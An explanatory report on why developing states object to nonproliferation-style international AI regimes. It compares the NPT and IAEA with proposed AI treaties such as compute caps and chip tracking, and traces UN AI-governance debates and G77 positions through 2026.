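# Developing states' objections to nonproliferation-style international AI regimes

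## How a nonproliferation regime works and what has been proposed for AI

A nonproliferation-style regime is a set of international rules that limit who may hold a dangerous technology, backed by inspections and supply controls. The model is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all its other parties from having the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check compliance. Since 2023, AI executives, researchers and António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, have suggested a similar regime for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many developing states distrust the idea. In their view, the NPT turned a technological head start into a legal privilege, and they want any AI agency to start by helping them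 gain the skills, computing power and access to the best models that they lack.

The strength of developing states' objections depends on which parts of the nuclear order an AI regime would adopt. Governments could conduct inspections without sorting states into two classes, or ration chips without creating an agency. People have used "an IAEA for AI" to mean several quite different combinations of these parts.

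### The parts of the nuclear order

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* separates the two classes of state by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then, and no other state can enter that class later. India first tested in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed out. Amending the treaty would require the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states and a majority of the parties.

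Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear state make them. Article II bars the other parties from making or receiving nuclear weapons, or seeking help to make them. Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. It also requires every party to withhold nuclear material and specialised equipment from those states unless inspection covers the material. This last duty is the basis in the treaty for supplier controls. In a separate body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting countries later agreed common lists of what to restrict.

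Articles IV to VI set out what the non-nuclear states get. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article V promises cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions for projects such as digging canals, an idea both superpowers later dropped. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

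One side of this exchange is firmer than the other. Inspectors can check whether a country is making a bomb, but not whether technology sharing is the "fullest possible", and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Much of the later dispute over the treaty's fairness stems from this difference. Some states had doubts from the beginning. According to the IAEA's record of the General Assembly vote in June 1968, Cuba, Tanzania, Zambia and Albania voted against the text, and the 21 abstainers included Brazil, India, Argentina and thirteen African states.

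Under safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material, a government declares what it holds and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. How much they may inspect depends on the state's status under the NPT. The IAEA's *Legally bound* reports that in September 2022, 181 states had comprehensive agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states had "voluntary offer" agreements, and three states outside the NPT (India, Israel and Pakistan) had agreements limited to listed items. The voluntary offers cover only civilian material and sites, according to the Arms Control Association. Many states without nuclear weapons have also signed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of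 the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force at the end of 2024, and only four had neither.

The IAEA's second, older job is to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy. Under its Statute, it must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The Statute's list of functions begins with research, the supply of materials and equipment, the exchange of information and the training of scientists, with safeguards fifth. Under two passages, the agency must bear in mind the needs of the "under-developed areas of the world". A member that wants a research reactor, for example, can ask for help, and the agency may send experts to review the plan and then arrange for other members to supply materials and equipment. This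 work is now called technical cooperation.

The order in which inspection duties developed matters for the AI debate. In 1957, the IAEA was to inspect mainly what it had supplied, plus whatever states asked it to inspect. In 1968, the NPT made inspection a general duty for non-nuclear-weapon states. Officials still present inspection as something states accept in exchange for technical help. The US Department of Energy (2021) says that a state gains access to technical opportunities and partnerships when it joins the NPT and brings a safeguards agreement into force.

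### What the AI proposals take from it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, popularised the comparison in 2023. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reported the company's idea that a body like the IAEA could restrict deployment, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. The first two powers cover permission and inspection, and the third is a first step towards controlling supply. The summary includes no equivalent of technical cooperation.

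Later, more technical work has mostly treated compute (the chips and computing power used to train and run models) as AI's counterpart to fissile material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks for inspectors: finding the compute, checking that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. It leaves out benefit-sharing and enforcement, which is reasonable for a technical report, but as a result this design work is further along on verification than on what states would get for agreeing to it.

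The most complete draft treaty among these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets two thresholds above which special rules apply, both measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table compares this design with the nuclear one.

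| Part | Nuclear order | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Five states keep weapons; the other NPT parties renounce them | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP for anyone; approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ |
| Control of supply | No nuclear exports to non-nuclear states without safeguards | Export controls on AI chips and on the inputs for making them; large groups of chips only in monitored sites |
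| Inspection | Comprehensive for non-nuclear states, voluntary for the five | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, interviews with researchers; separate US and Chinese verification |
| Decisions | IAEA Board of Governors and General Conference | An Executive Council that starts with the United States and China |
| What states get in return | Peaceful technology, technical cooperation, a promise of disarmament talks | Security, and access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses |

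The limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a country training an equivalent from scratch at that scale would exceed the upper threshold. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, 16 such chips would reach the lower threshold in roughly two weeks and the upper one in roughly four years. A university could therefore train small models without asking anyone, but an ambitious national AI programme could not operate that way.

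Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise let capabilities increase under a fixed compute cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might enforce such a ban. Its example of a verification authority is a technical body with staff from "certain signatory countries". The AI proposal is more restrictive than the NPT, which forbids a weapon but protects research for peaceful purposes in Article IV. A compute threshold would apply whatever the purpose of the training, so a very large model meant for hospitals or farm advice would face the same limit as one meant for cyberattacks. The drafters respond that the danger lies in the capability itself, and that existing AI would stay in use.

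Proposals differ most in whether they bind the leading countries. Some aim only to limit the spread of AI to other countries. Scher and colleagues, in their survey of rival strategies, describe one such approach as "race ahead while slowing opponents". The closest existing policy is the US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such a regime would resemble the NPT without Article VI, because the leading countries would keep building while the rest accepted limits. The complaint about two classes of state applies fully to it.

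Licensing is a milder variant. An international standard would let anyone who passed the same safety tests build AI systems. Latecomers could qualify for a licence, whereas the status of nuclear-weapon state is closed to them. But someone has to write the tests, and they may cost more than poorer countries can pay.

The Scher draft is at the other end of the range, because it would stop American and Chinese developers along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among its drawbacks. The simplest version of the objection, that the strong exempt themselves, therefore doesn't apply, but two others do. First, the ban covers new training, so those who trained large models before the agreement could keep using them, much like the states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers because they tested a weapon before 1967. Second, the United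 States and China would run the council, and states that stayed out would face sanctions and, if needed, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities" and say the council could expand. They may well be right that no halt could work without the United States and China. Kenya or Brazil could accept that and still ask why it should sign before it has a vote.

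### The UN's course since 2023

Guterres took up the comparison within weeks of the executives. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, a press briefing of 12 June 2023, he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised as "knowledge-based" and as having some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create one. He was less specific a month later in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets aviation standards, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses science. The purpose of the last two is not to restrict access to a technology. He also told the Council that AI differs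 from nuclear material because powerful models are already public, they move across borders almost without trace, and private companies lead the field.

He then convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts from 33 countries serving in their personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend an agency. The members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They described the IAEA's "grand bargain" as shared peaceful benefits in exchange for guarantees against further weaponisation, and doubted that it would work for AI. They argued that weaponised AI, unlike nuclear weapons, will be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide. This argument is persuasive for AI in general but weaker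 for frontier training, which at present needs thousands of specialised chips in one programme. Scher and colleagues base their whole inspection scheme on that requirement.

The body did not rule out a future agency. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the body, told reporters that the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. The members named developments that might justify a formal process, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain. They outlined functions for a future agency, including verification, and suggested that pooled research and shared benefits might form part of the bargain. They also found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI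 governance initiatives outside the UN.

In August 2025, governments created two bodies, neither of which has powers of inspection. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in early 2026. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports that in June 2026 the Panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether people misuse the systems or the systems act by themselves. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. There Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to verify risks, and a Global Fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses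 Safety, Human Rights*).

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown hosted by Barbados and the UN, Guterres went further and asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put credible, independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's news service carried by allAfrica, lists the framework's elements as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply them. The list includes inspection and assistance, as the nuclear regime does, but it does not restrict permission or supply, since it has no cap on training, no chip controls and no separate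 class of states.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine "because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Like reactor safety rules, this approach targets companies, so it gives developing states much less to object to than a treaty about who may build the technology. But Guterres can only invite governments to act, and he leaves office at the end of December. Governments that take up his call could still add thresholds or export rules.

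### Who speaks for developing states

Four groups of states appear throughout this report. The Group of 77 (G77), which 77 countries founded in 1964, now has more than 130 members and is the developing countries' main negotiating bloc at the UN. The African Union has 55 member states, which cover the whole continent, and has its own institutions and policies. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 members, was formed by states that refused to join either Cold War bloc, and it has long been the main group speaking for non-nuclear developing states at NPT meetings. BRICS is a smaller group of large emerging economies: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, joined since by Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia belong to all four.

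China is a founding member of BRICS and an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement. It does not count itself a member of the G77 but supports its positions, which is why the bloc signs its statements "the Group of 77 and China". It is also one of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states and one of the two countries that lead in frontier AI. An American-led nonproliferation regime would mainly target China, while the Scher draft would give it one of the first two seats on the council. Most G77 states could expect neither to be the main target nor to get one of those seats.

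## Why many developing states say the NPT froze inequality

João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former Brazilian foreign minister who represented Brazil at the UN from 1968 to 1971, made the best-known version of this complaint about the NPT. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were freezing the distribution of world power, and that the treaty was their main instrument for doing so. He presented the argument in a December 1970 lecture at the Inter-American Defense College, published as *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*. Araújo Castro (1971) expanded it six months later for visiting students from Brazil's war college, and an English version, *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (1972), followed.

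### The freezing of world power

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Araújo Castro said, the superpowers kept competing but worked together to avoid a war, and they came to want stability more than disarmament. Diplomats, he said, began to talk about détente instead of peace and arms control instead of disarmament. He added that the goal of development for three quarters of humanity had shrunk in the same way, to "a tolerable state of poverty".

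His evidence was the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiated the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired it jointly. Each brought four allies, and eight other countries, including Brazil and India, were supposed to mediate. He said the mediators had perhaps done their job too well, because the superpowers reconciled and then set about disarming the mediators. He described the committee's programme as disarming countries that were already disarmed.

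He then compared the treaty to the UN Charter. The Charter, in force since 24 October 1945, gives five states permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council. The NPT gives a similar privilege to states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. He thought both dates were arbitrary. The five permanent members can block any amendment to the Charter, and the nuclear-weapon states can block any amendment to the NPT. The only justification he could find for dividing states into two classes was the belief that power brings prudence, which treats strong countries as adult and responsible and weak ones as neither. He considered this belief contrary to all historical evidence.

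The part of Araújo Castro's argument that matters most for AI is his claim that the NPT extended great-power privilege to science and technology, when the UN Charter had confined it to peace and security. By "power" he meant scientific and technological power as well as military, political and economic power. He saw the same tendency where rich countries urged poor ones to slow their population growth or worried about the pollution that new industry would bring. He said that stabilising many countries at their current economic level would keep them at a very low one. Brazil had asked for one per cent of world military spending to go to development, which he called "one per cent of human madness". The UN's development programme had at most $230 million a year, about a tenth of one per cent of that spending.

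His own account complicates the picture of rich against poor. He said the treaty mainly aimed to keep West Germany and Japan, both industrial powers, from getting the bomb, and he spoke for a military government that wanted Brazil to rise. Souza (2014), in *O resgate da discussão sobre o "congelamento do poder mundial"*, traces how Brazil's governments under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Dilma Rousseff revived his phrase after 2003, largely to press for a permanent Brazilian seat on the Security Council. She asks whether Brazil wants to end the hierarchy or join the top of it, and concludes that the two aims can coexist. India's case is ambiguous in the same way.

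### India's case, in public and in private

India's representative in Geneva, V.C. Trivedi, set out his government's objections on 28 September 1967, a month after the superpowers had tabled matching drafts. His argument, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), was more technical than Araújo Castro's. He claimed that new countries build nuclear weapons because existing nuclear powers keep building them. He recalled that British and French delegates had themselves warned of this in the 1950s, and that France and China had since tested nuclear weapons. He therefore argued that a treaty that left the five nuclear powers free to expand their arsenals would fail to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

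Trivedi also judged the draft by a legal standard the General Assembly had set in 1965, when it asked for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He found no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", because the draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble but imposed a prohibition on states without nuclear weapons.

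His proposed repairs were specific:

- Every state, nuclear or not, would promise to make no more nuclear weapons.
- Inspection would apply to everyone. The drafters could simply delete the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from the inspection article, and its strictness would then depend on what the nuclear powers would accept for themselves.
- The treaty would not restrict nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as excavation. India was "devoutly in favour" of stopping weapons, he said, and equally in favour of spreading peaceful technology.
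- A separate article would commit the nuclear powers to disarmament. India would have preferred a fixed programme but recognised that the five would refuse one.

The first of these proposals would have let the five nuclear-weapon states keep the bombs they already had. In 1967 India was asking for an equal rule from then on, and was willing to accept that existing holdings would stay unequal and preserve the five's head start. In this respect its counter-proposal looks more like the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted than like the NPT.

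The complaint also came from outside the poor and non-aligned countries. At the same meeting, Romania, a Soviet ally, warned that a treaty without disarmament would "legalize the division of the world" into nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The drafters then added a disarmament article, Article VI, roughly as Trivedi had suggested. India still abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and called the new article an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Documents from that April help explain why. *NPT@50*, published by IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, reports a confidential note by M.A. Husain, Trivedi's successor in Geneva. Husain doubted that a treaty about the spread of weapons was the right place for disarmament measures, and he thought India's distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable". He nevertheless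 advised his government to keep complaining about growing arsenals, to justify its decision not to sign. A committee of senior officials recommended voting for any improvements on disarmament while explaining that they did not go far enough. The government wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, chiefly because of China.

So, at least by the spring of 1968, no redrafting of the treaty would have brought India in. That is a good reason to doubt that India stayed out over fairness. It doesn't show that the objections were wrong, since the inspection rules were one-sided whatever Husain thought privately. But negotiators of any later treaty have reason to ask which objections a state would drop if they met its demands.

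Thirty years later, in May 1998, India exploded five nuclear devices. Jaswant Singh, the prime minister's senior adviser on defence, used the same argument to defend the tests in an American journal article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). Husain had already spoken of "atomic apartheid" in Geneva, but Singh added an argument about time. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so its two classes of state were in principle temporary. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, they made the classes permanent and, in his view, legitimised the five nuclear powers' arsenals for good. He argued that India could have lived with an undeclared capability while nobody had formally approved nuclear weapons, but not after the extension.

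Singh also used the five powers' own reasoning against them, asking why nuclear deterrence would fail in India if it keeps the West safe. He pointed out that many countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea, are protected by the American deterrent, and that nuclear powers face no penalty for helping others to proliferate, a reference to China's help to Pakistan. He called for either disarmament for all or equal security for all. The last part of his article was headed "Join the Club", and India built its own deterrent while continuing to call for disarmament.

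Critics in the region immediately saw the weakness in India's argument. A writer in Himal Southasian, a South Asian magazine, replied that the nuclear threat to India had been shrinking before its tests, and that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". India was now using an objection to nuclear privilege to justify claiming that privilege for itself. Pakistan conducted its own tests two weeks later, as defenders of the NPT would have predicted.

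### What became of the promise of peaceful technology

The non-nuclear states had reason to expect generous treatment under Article IV. In March 1967, India's government told parliament that a treaty must not impede nuclear science in developing countries, and others shared the worry. According to a United Nations record of the debate, sponsors of the General Assembly's 1968 resolution tried to ease it by adding a paragraph expressing the conviction that all signatories would be able to acquire nuclear material for peaceful use.

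The treaty forbade non-nuclear states one technology they considered peaceful: nuclear charges for excavation, which are physically bombs. Wrobel (2017), in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, describes the right to peaceful explosions as Brazil's "perfect symbol of independence in the nuclear field". States that gave up this right lost nothing, because nuclear excavation turned out to be impractical. The ban is the closest nuclear parallel to a cap on AI training, but advanced AI already has large civilian uses, so a state that gives up training its own models gives up something of known value.

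In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. The next year, seven exporting countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published common export rules in 1978. Members agreed to be especially sparing in exporting equipment for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, because both processes can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

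The suppliers' restraint applied even to buyers that had joined the NPT and accepted full inspection. To many developing states, it looked as if a group of sellers in which they had no vote had narrowed what Article IV seemed to promise when they signed. The suppliers could answer that Article IV protects peaceful uses only "in conformity with" the ban on weapons, and that it obliges nobody to sell a particular machine. They could also cite India's 1974 nuclear test as a reason for restraint. The article's wording is loose enough to support both readings.

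The Nuclear Suppliers Group's treatment of India damaged its case more. From 1992 its members refused major nuclear exports to any country that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear material, except the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. In September 2008, after a long American campaign, they exempted India. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and gained access to foreign reactors and fuel, which is much of what other states had obtained by renouncing weapons. The group decides by consensus, so Brazil and South Africa, both members by then, also allowed the exemption.

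The exemption supports Araújo Castro's claim that the rules bend to power. But it also shows that the treaty's 1967 cutoff could be relaxed, though only for a country as large and strategically useful as India. Sanaa Alvira, in a commentary summarised in *Memo from New York* (2026) from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, argues that India now benefits from the treaty it never joined, partly because the treaty puts some pressure on China. India's Permanent Mission to the UN still calls for a "global and non-discriminatory" framework for disarmament.

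### Brazil's long way in

Brazil tested the claim about technology more directly than India did, because it wanted to master the whole fuel cycle, from uranium ore to reactor fuel. Wrobel concludes that this aim was mainly peaceful, "despite the existence of a military dimension". In the mid-1970s Brazil ordered eight power plants and enrichment technology from West Germany. Sérgio Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat who served in the Geneva delegation in the 1960s, recalls in *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts* (2017) that American opposition and Brazil's own money problems delayed the programme. The armed forces then started a parallel project outside international inspection, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium with its own centrifuges.

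Duarte gives several reasons why Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. Nearly every other country had already joined, including Argentina, its neighbour and supposed rival, in 1995. Brazil's refusal fed suspicion that it wanted a bomb, and growing obstacles to buying industrial materials threatened its wider economy. Brazil faced no danger that nuclear weapons would have helped with, and its diplomats thought they could press for disarmament better from inside the treaty. Brazil's Congress approved accession on the stated understanding that the nuclear powers would act to end the arms race and eliminate their weapons.

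Brazil's case shows how supplier controls work on a state that has the means to resist. No inspector could compel Brazil to sign the NPT, but exporters could withhold technology if it refused. Critics see this as coercion, while defenders would say the incentives worked as intended, and both descriptions are fair. The treaty kept Brazil from building nuclear weapons but did not require it to give up its nuclear technology. Brazil opened a commercial enrichment plant at Resende in 2006, under safeguards, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

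Since joining the NPT, Brazil has used the treaty's link between nonproliferation and disarmament to resist further restrictions. Its 2008 defence strategy rules out any widening of the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, and Brazil has declined the additional protocol on this ground. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted to make the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and plutonium technology, Brazil and Argentina refused. A June 2011 compromise lets a regional inspection arrangement substitute for the protocol "pending" its entry into force. The two countries have had such an arrangement since 1991, when they set up a joint agency to account for each other's nuclear material. Duarte reads the wording as creating no duty to sign the protocol, while some analysts think it implies that the two countries should eventually sign.

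### Technical cooperation

For most developing states, the everyday part of the bargain is the IAEA's technical cooperation, which reaches about 150 countries and territories in fields such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management. Much of the resentment comes from how governments pay for it. The agency funds inspections from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute according to an agreed scale. That budget now exceeds €400 million a year, and well over a third of it goes to safeguards. It also covers the staff who manage technical cooperation, but the projects depend mainly on a separate fund of voluntary contributions, for which governments set a target of between €90 million and €100 million a year in the mid-2020s.

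The target is roughly €600,000 for each of 150 countries, before any extra gifts for particular projects. That is enough to equip a laboratory or train a group of radiologists, but not to build a nuclear industry. Developing members have asked for decades for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". Donors usually come close to the target, so the fund is steadier than one might expect of a voluntary one. Still, members can lose their vote in the agency if they fall behind on their assessed dues, but face no comparable sanction for giving less than their share to the fund.

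Researchers have mostly studied whether civilian nuclear help spread nuclear weapons, a focus that reflects the interests of those who commission the research. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries which received such help from other states were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion about the IAEA's own projects in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

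If Fuhrmann is right, suppliers had grounds to withhold some of what Article IV encouraged them to share. But causation is hard to establish, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help. None of the three studies measures whether the help improved hospitals, farms and power grids more than the same money spent elsewhere would have, which is what developing states care about most.

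### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

Article VI has a mixed record. The nuclear powers have cut the world's stockpile substantially, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But Washington and Moscow achieved most of that reduction between themselves as the Cold War ended, and Duarte notes that no disarmament negotiations have taken place under the NPT itself. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal. Araújo Castro dismissed Article VI as "innocuous" in 1970, and it has never given the non-nuclear states a means of forcing faster disarmament.

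Developing states' main opportunity to apply pressure comes every five years, when the parties review the treaty and try to agree a final document by consensus. The 2000 conference produced thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, which Brazil helped to draft, and the 2010 conference agreed a further plan. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to agree a final document. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, also failed, after its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had put forward four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Three conferences in a row had never failed before. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

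The talks broke down over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a disputed paragraph on Iran's breaches of its obligations, which included a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the references to Iran. When Viet proposed agreeing at least on a better review procedure, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. The 2015 talks failed over a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 talks failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. It would therefore be wrong to count the three collapses as a revolt by developing states against an unequal treaty.

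The draft text that the conference failed to adopt supports these states' complaint better than the failure itself does. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the draft "very modest" and notes that it would have reaffirmed the treaty and decisions from 1995, 2000 and 2010. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the lack of meaningful new disarmament steps to the "intransigence" of the treaty's five nuclear-armed states. Even a successful conference would thus have repeated promises up to thirty years old. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, is harsher in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), writing that the parties have now gone through three conferences without agreeing "a single substantive sentence about nuclear disarmament".

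### Why most developing states joined and stayed

The treaty has 191 parties, including almost every member of the G77, which would be hard to explain if it served only to keep weak states in their place. Most never had a realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little by joining, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. According to a United Nations record, one delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 1966 that a country that acquired nuclear weapons would push its neighbours to do the same, so renouncing them was "far from being a sacrifice".

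Latin American governments acted on this reasoning before the NPT existed. In 1967 they signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons throughout the region and gives no regional member special privileges. Four other inhabited regions followed, and Duarte counts 113 countries in such zones. South Africa went further and dismantled a small arsenal before joining the NPT. States like these plainly do not object to restraint as such. The regimes they wrote for themselves show that they would accept one rule that binds every member and that outside powers are asked to respect.

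The 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely is the strongest evidence in its defence. The treaty's original term was ending, and a majority of the parties could have extended it for a fixed period and kept the threat of ending it. Instead, more than a hundred governments sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension, and the conference adopted the extension without a vote. Graham and Shaw (1998) cite among the reasons a belief that additional nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham had led the American effort at the conference. In exchange, reluctant governments got a stronger review process, a list of principles on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East.

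Consent of this kind deserves weight, but a state may consent to a treaty it considers unequal because it prefers that to no treaty. At the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva in the 1970s, Sweden's representative called the NPT "discriminatory by nature" but argued that the whole world should support it anyway. The 1995 bargain also disappointed states that had hoped for more. Non-nuclear states gave up their one chance to let the treaty lapse in return for a review process that has failed at four of the six conferences since. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

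The claim that the NPT froze inequality holds up much better for legal privilege than for world power. The treaty still limits nuclear-weapon status to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the non-nuclear states have found no way to enforce the promises they received in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons. But nine states now have nuclear weapons instead of five, Brazil enriches uranium, and China and India have become major economic powers. Souza recounts that Antonio Patriota, Brazil's foreign minister from 2011 to 2013, spoke of a "partial" unfreezing, in which economic power had shifted to emerging countries while the institutions stayed as they were.

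## What the G77, the African Union, India and Brazil have said about AI at the UN

Until recently, governments hardly mentioned AI at the UN. Guterres told the Global Dialogue in July 2026 that only two other leaders mentioned AI when he raised it in his first opening address to the General Assembly, in 2017, according to an automatic transcript of the Dialogue's first day (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). Khalilur Rahman, Bangladesh's foreign minister and the president of the Assembly's 2026 session, counted 128 delegations that brought up AI in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The 2026 debate had 194 speakers, so about two in three discussed AI. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that AI came up in more speeches than climate change or human rights.

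Rahman's count measures how fast attention grew, but not what the speakers wanted. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), a round-up of the September speeches, quotes Türkiye's president calling for a UN convention on AI and Nigeria's vice president refusing to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Most developing countries shared one demand, for a larger part in writing the rules, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report.

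The G77, African governments, India and Brazil have all made that demand, and all four treat AI mainly as a development issue. They have said much less about the nuclear order. The G77 never mentioned the NPT or the IAEA in six statements on AI between January 2025 and July 2026. The claim that developing states oppose "an NPT for AI" is therefore mostly inferred from their statements on other subjects.

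### The G77

The G77 speaks through its chair, Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. Its statements all have the same title, so only their dates distinguish them. The first in this series came on 17 January 2025, when governments in New York were starting to negotiate the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In that day's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), the bloc put the digital divide first, saying that many developing countries lack connections, skills and expertise and that AI could widen the gap. It also wanted the Dialogue to have a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would decide the outcome.

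On 19 February 2025, the G77 proposed a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence. Government representatives would form the panel's plenary, member states would elect its bureau, and independent experts would staff its working groups. The Dialogue would have one track for governments and another for companies, academics and civil society, and it would lead to "shared governance frameworks". Neither body was meant to inspect anything, so we can infer little from the proposal about what the G77 would think of an inspectorate.

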